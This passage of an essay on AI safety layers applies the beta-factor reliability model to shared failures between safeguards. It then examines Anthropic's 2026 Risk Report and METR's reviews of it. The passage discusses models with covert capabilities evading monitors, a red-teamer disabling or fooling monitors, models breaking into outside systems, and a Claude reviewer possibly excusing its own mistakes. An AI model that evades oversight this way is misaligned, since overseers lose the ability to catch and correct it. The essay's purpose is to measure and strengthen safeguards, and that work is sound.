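Reliability engineers also have a simple way to estimate how much dependence costs. In the 1970s, the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model for sets of similar safety equipment. It divides each layer's failures into two groups. A fraction, β, comes from causes that defeat every layer at once, and the rest happen independently. For two layers that each have a miss rate of q:

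**pair's miss rate = β × q + ((1 − β) × q)²**

The first term covers failures that the layers share, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If each layer misses 10% of hazards and a tenth of those misses are shared, the first term is 1% and the second is 0.81%.

| Each layer misses | Pair misses, if independent | Pair misses, with a tenth in common | How many times worse |
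|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

As the layers get better, dependence between them matters more relative to the predicted risk. Separate failures coincide extremely rarely, so almost everything that gets through does so because of a common cause. If attackers make a million attempts against two layers that each miss 0.1%, the expected number of successes is one if the layers fail independently, but about 100 under the beta-factor model.

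Reducing the common fraction can help almost as much as improving the layers themselves. For two layers that each miss 0.1%, cutting the common fraction from 10% to 1% lowers the pair's miss rate to about 1 in 91,000. Keeping the fraction at 10% and cutting each layer's miss rate tenfold lowers it to 1 in 100,000. Adding more layers of the same kind soon helps very little. A third layer with a 10% miss rate would lower the figure in the top row from 1.8% to about 1.1%, and no number of further layers could bring it below 1%.

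The result depends heavily on β, which engineers rarely know precisely. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist that scores how well a plant has separated its equipment, used different designs and trained its staff. For sensors and valves, the score gives a β between 1% and 10%.

Nobody has a comparable record of failures for AI safeguards. Ghanem lists six things that two models may have in common, which is something like the start of a checklist: data, ancestry, training procedure, tools and prompts, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Buying the checker from a different vendor changes the training procedure and part of the ancestry, but usually not the data. Given how often different models make the same mistakes, a β of 10% would probably be optimistic for two AI checkers. At a β of 50%, two layers that each miss 1 in 1,000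 hazards would both miss about 1 in 2,000.

Like THERP, the formula cannot represent people who relax because another layer exists, since it holds q fixed. When layers share some failures, less relaxation is needed to cancel the benefit of adding a second layer. Suppose a layer working alone misses 0.1% of hazards. If two such layers failed independently, the pair would do no better than the original layer once each became 32 times as likely to miss a hazard. If they had a tenth of their failures in common, a ninefold increase would be enough to cancel the benefit.

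### Tests that would reveal coupling

The most direct test of coupling is to measure a layer's performance twice, once when the people running it know about the other layers and once when they think theirs is the only one. A software company could add changes with known flaws to the review queue, with a note on a random half saying that an AI had already approved them. If reviewers missed more flaws in that half, the difference in miss rates would measure the coupling.

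This experiment is practical only for layers that fail fairly often. By the usual experimental standards, detecting an increase in the miss rate from 10% to 15% takes about 700 flawed changes in each half, while detecting one from 0.1% to 0.15% takes about 78,000. The company must also deceive its reviewers for a while, and those who find out may ignore such notes later. A short experiment cannot show whether reviewers' skills fade over months of relying on a tool. To detect that, Ghanem recommends regularly measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch without the tool.

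A developer can test an AI layer by changing one sentence in the prompt and rerunning the same situation thousands of times, as Anthropic did after its cybersecurity incidents. These reruns are inexpensive, but a model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test than it does in ordinary use.

Planted faults are useful because the tester knows how many there are. Ghanem describes DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, in which AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) that the organizers had planted in software. The systems also found 18 real flaws, but the organizers could not calculate a catch rate for these because they did not know how many the systems had missed.

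A planted fault may be easier for a layer to spot than a natural one, or already familiar to it. Ghanem cites a study by Ding and colleagues in which an AI model scored 68% on a common test for detecting security flaws. When the researchers removed duplicated and mislabeled examples, its score fell to about 3%. Test sets also need examples without flaws, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Developers have to keep the sets secret and replace them regularly, or an attacker could learn which flaws the layer can recognize.

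Planting faults among ordinary work may also keep reviewers more alert, because they expect to find one. But the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues, so a company that stops after a month can't assume its reviewers still catch faults at that rate.

Some signs of coupling take very little effort to collect. Ghanem suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrules a machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. If an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and about 20 are wrong, a reviewer who accepted all 1,000 has missed every mistake. A company can also record the reviewer's judgment before revealing the machine's answer and measure how often the two differ. Both measures could reveal that the company has one working layer instead of two, though neither explains why the reviewer goes along with the machine.

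A developer also needs each layer's conditional miss rate. The simplest way to measure it is to send planted hazards through all the layers in their normal order and record where each one stops. People have to know about the other layers as they normally would, or the test will leave out their reliance on one another. The measured rate includes the effects of both shared blind spots and relaxation, as the risk estimate requires. The developer still needs the comparison between informed and uninformed reviewers to find out which of the two to fix.

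Ghanem would repeat such measurements whenever a developer changes the model, vendor or fine-tuning on either side of a pair, and would keep the results with the decisions they supported. To check for coupling, the developer also has to retest layers that nobody changed, such as the people who review what a new filter lets through. Five layers form ten pairs, so retesting every pair after each update would soon become impractical. A developer could start with the layers whose operators can see what changed and those that would have to catch the changed layer's mistakes.

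### Rare failures leave few data

A second layer's conditional miss rate is hardest to measure when the first layer is good, because few hazards reach the second. Suppose each of two layers misses 0.1% of hazards. A developer who plants 100,000 hazards can expect about 100 to get past the first layer. If the second layer is independent, it will probably catch all of them. If the layers share a tenth of their failures, it will miss about ten.

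A test of that size can therefore expose serious dependence, but it cannot confirm independence. Even if the second layer caught all 100, its miss rate on hazards that get past the first layer could still plausibly be as high as 3%. The pair might then miss 3 hazards in 100,000, 30 times the rate expected if the layers were independent. To support a claim of one miss in a million, testers would have to plant about three million hazards like those the layers will meet in use, and none could get past both layers.

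Searching records of real use has the same problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found its four break-ins. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records in which the model might have had internet access, but missed the fourth incident because it overlooked the group of records that contained it. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs such as public internet addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

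That is reassuring about how often models broke into outside systems, but four incidents are too few to estimate how often two safeguards miss the same incident. They are also too few to test the search well, because a method that finds all four known cases could still miss about half of all such cases. Claude was also reviewing the behavior of Claude models, so if it tends to excuse the mistakes it makes itself, the search could have missed those too. The initial scan did not have this weakness, because finding an internet address in a record does not depend on a model's judgment.

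When data are this scarce, a safety case can still give a range of risk estimates, such as the risk if the layers fail independently, if they share a tenth of their failures, and if they share half. If the risk is acceptable even in the worst of these cases, the developer does not need to know β precisely.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering the period up to July 15, reads much like a safety case and shows how far current practice has come. In one part, Anthropic considers whether a misaligned model with powerful access inside an organization could tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, for example by spoiling safety research. Anthropic makes its argument in eight numbered claims, states its confidence in each, and describes its monitoring, isolated environments, code reviews and blocking filters.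 It rates the risk as low, up from very low in February.

The argument does state an important dependence. Its first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities," meaning the ability to evade the oversight Anthropic relies on. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company itself says many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A model that could hide its intentions might pass the tests before release, avoid the monitors afterward and get harmful code through review. In the terms of the beta-factor model, covert capability would be a common cause. Anthropic does not give a figure for how much worse the other layers would perform if a model had it.

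A figure would also matter for another of Anthropic's claims. The company expects to mitigate most kinds of catastrophic harm from internal use, partly because a model would need many attempts to cause it and monitors would probably catch at least one. Suppose monitors have a 20% chance of catching each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one in 20 is about 99%. But if there is a 10% chance that the monitors cannot detect this kind of behavior at all, the overall chance falls to 89%, and more attempts could never raise it above 90%.

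Anthropic also considers a model that is misaligned across a broad range of situations without the company knowing. It calls harm from such a model "somewhat likely to be mitigated." Mowshowitz disagreed, reasoning that misalignment nobody knows about has already escaped detection, so later safeguards are unlikely to stop it either. This is a good argument about conditional miss rates, but it may go too far, because an isolated environment or access limits might still contain a model that had fooled every monitor.

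METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. From examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR got the impression that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

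A model's limited ability is an unusual kind of protection because developers are working to remove it, not maintain it. It also supports the other layers, since a less capable model is easier to monitor, contain and catch. As models become more capable, the damage they could do, the safeguards' miss rates and the fraction of failures in common might all rise together. A safety case that relies on limited ability should include an estimate of how capable a model can become before the argument no longer holds.

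METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test that suggests how this could happen. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Current models write out much of their planning, so monitors that can read it are more likely to catch them. This protection would shrink if later models could plan without leaving readable notes.

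An outside review is also a layer, and the review by Jurkovic and colleagues depended on the layer before it. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had little chance of finding a problem that the company had overlooked. They called their review "relatively lightweight." Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. They expect different terms for future reviews.

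METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but called several supporting claims weak. METR based its agreement partly on weeks of use without a major incident. A short period without incidents is limited evidence. Six weeks without one, for example, would not rule out an average of one every two weeks. An incident-free record also doesn't show whether the safeguards worked or the models had not yet tried to get past them.

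These reviews also take time. METR published its October review 97 days after the end of the period that Anthropic's report covered. A developer may change models, monitors or staffing several times in that time, and each change can alter how well the other layers work.

### Would these demands discourage useful layers?

Developers could reasonably object that this testing would make safety worse. A company that must prove a filter's independence before using it might leave the filter out. Smaller companies might be unable to afford the tests. Dependent layers can also still be useful, as the drop from 10% to 1.8% in the beta-factor example shows.

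The chemical industry answers most of this objection by separating the decision to install a safeguard from the decision to count it in the risk estimate. A plant can keep an alarm that shares a sensor with its automatic shutdown, but it cannot use the alarm to claim that the risk is ten times lower. An AI developer could likewise add any filter it wanted and would need evidence only when its safety case multiplied the estimated risk by that filter's miss rate.

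Giving an untested layer no credit gives a company little incentive to keep it. Ghanem's proposed framework for automated software security has this problem. It lets a machine act with less human supervision if an independent check is available, but an AI checker with the same origins as the model it checks doesn't count toward this, however many copies the company runs. This rule sensibly avoids counting the same judgment several times. But such a checker can still catch random slips, and a company that got no credit for it might switch it off to save money.

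It would be better to give an untested second layer partial credit. A regulator could assume that it misses half of what gets past the first, which is close to the "high" level of dependence in the nuclear industry's THERP method. If the first layer misses 10%, the developer could then claim 5% for the pair. If tests showed that the second layer misses only 20% of what gets past the first, the developer could claim 2%. The developer would gain something from adding the layer and more from testing it. The 50% figure is arbitrary and may be too generous for two copies of the same model.

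Partial credit does not account for coupling, because adding a second layer may make the first one worse. At a minimum, a developer should therefore measure the first layer again after adding the second, under ordinary working conditions. This takes less work than proving that the two layers are independent, because the first layer meets every hazard and so produces data quickly. If the first layer's miss rate has doubled, the new layer gets no credit under the same 50% rule.

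Some layers should probably be discouraged. Ghanem hypothesizes that when an AI system takes very many actions, people who must approve every one will catch fewer errors than people who carefully inspect a sample, provided that firm limits apply to what the system can do. He says the hypothesis would be refuted if people who approve every action caught the same share of errors as the number of actions rose. A company could run that experiment with planted errors before deciding to require human approval for every action.
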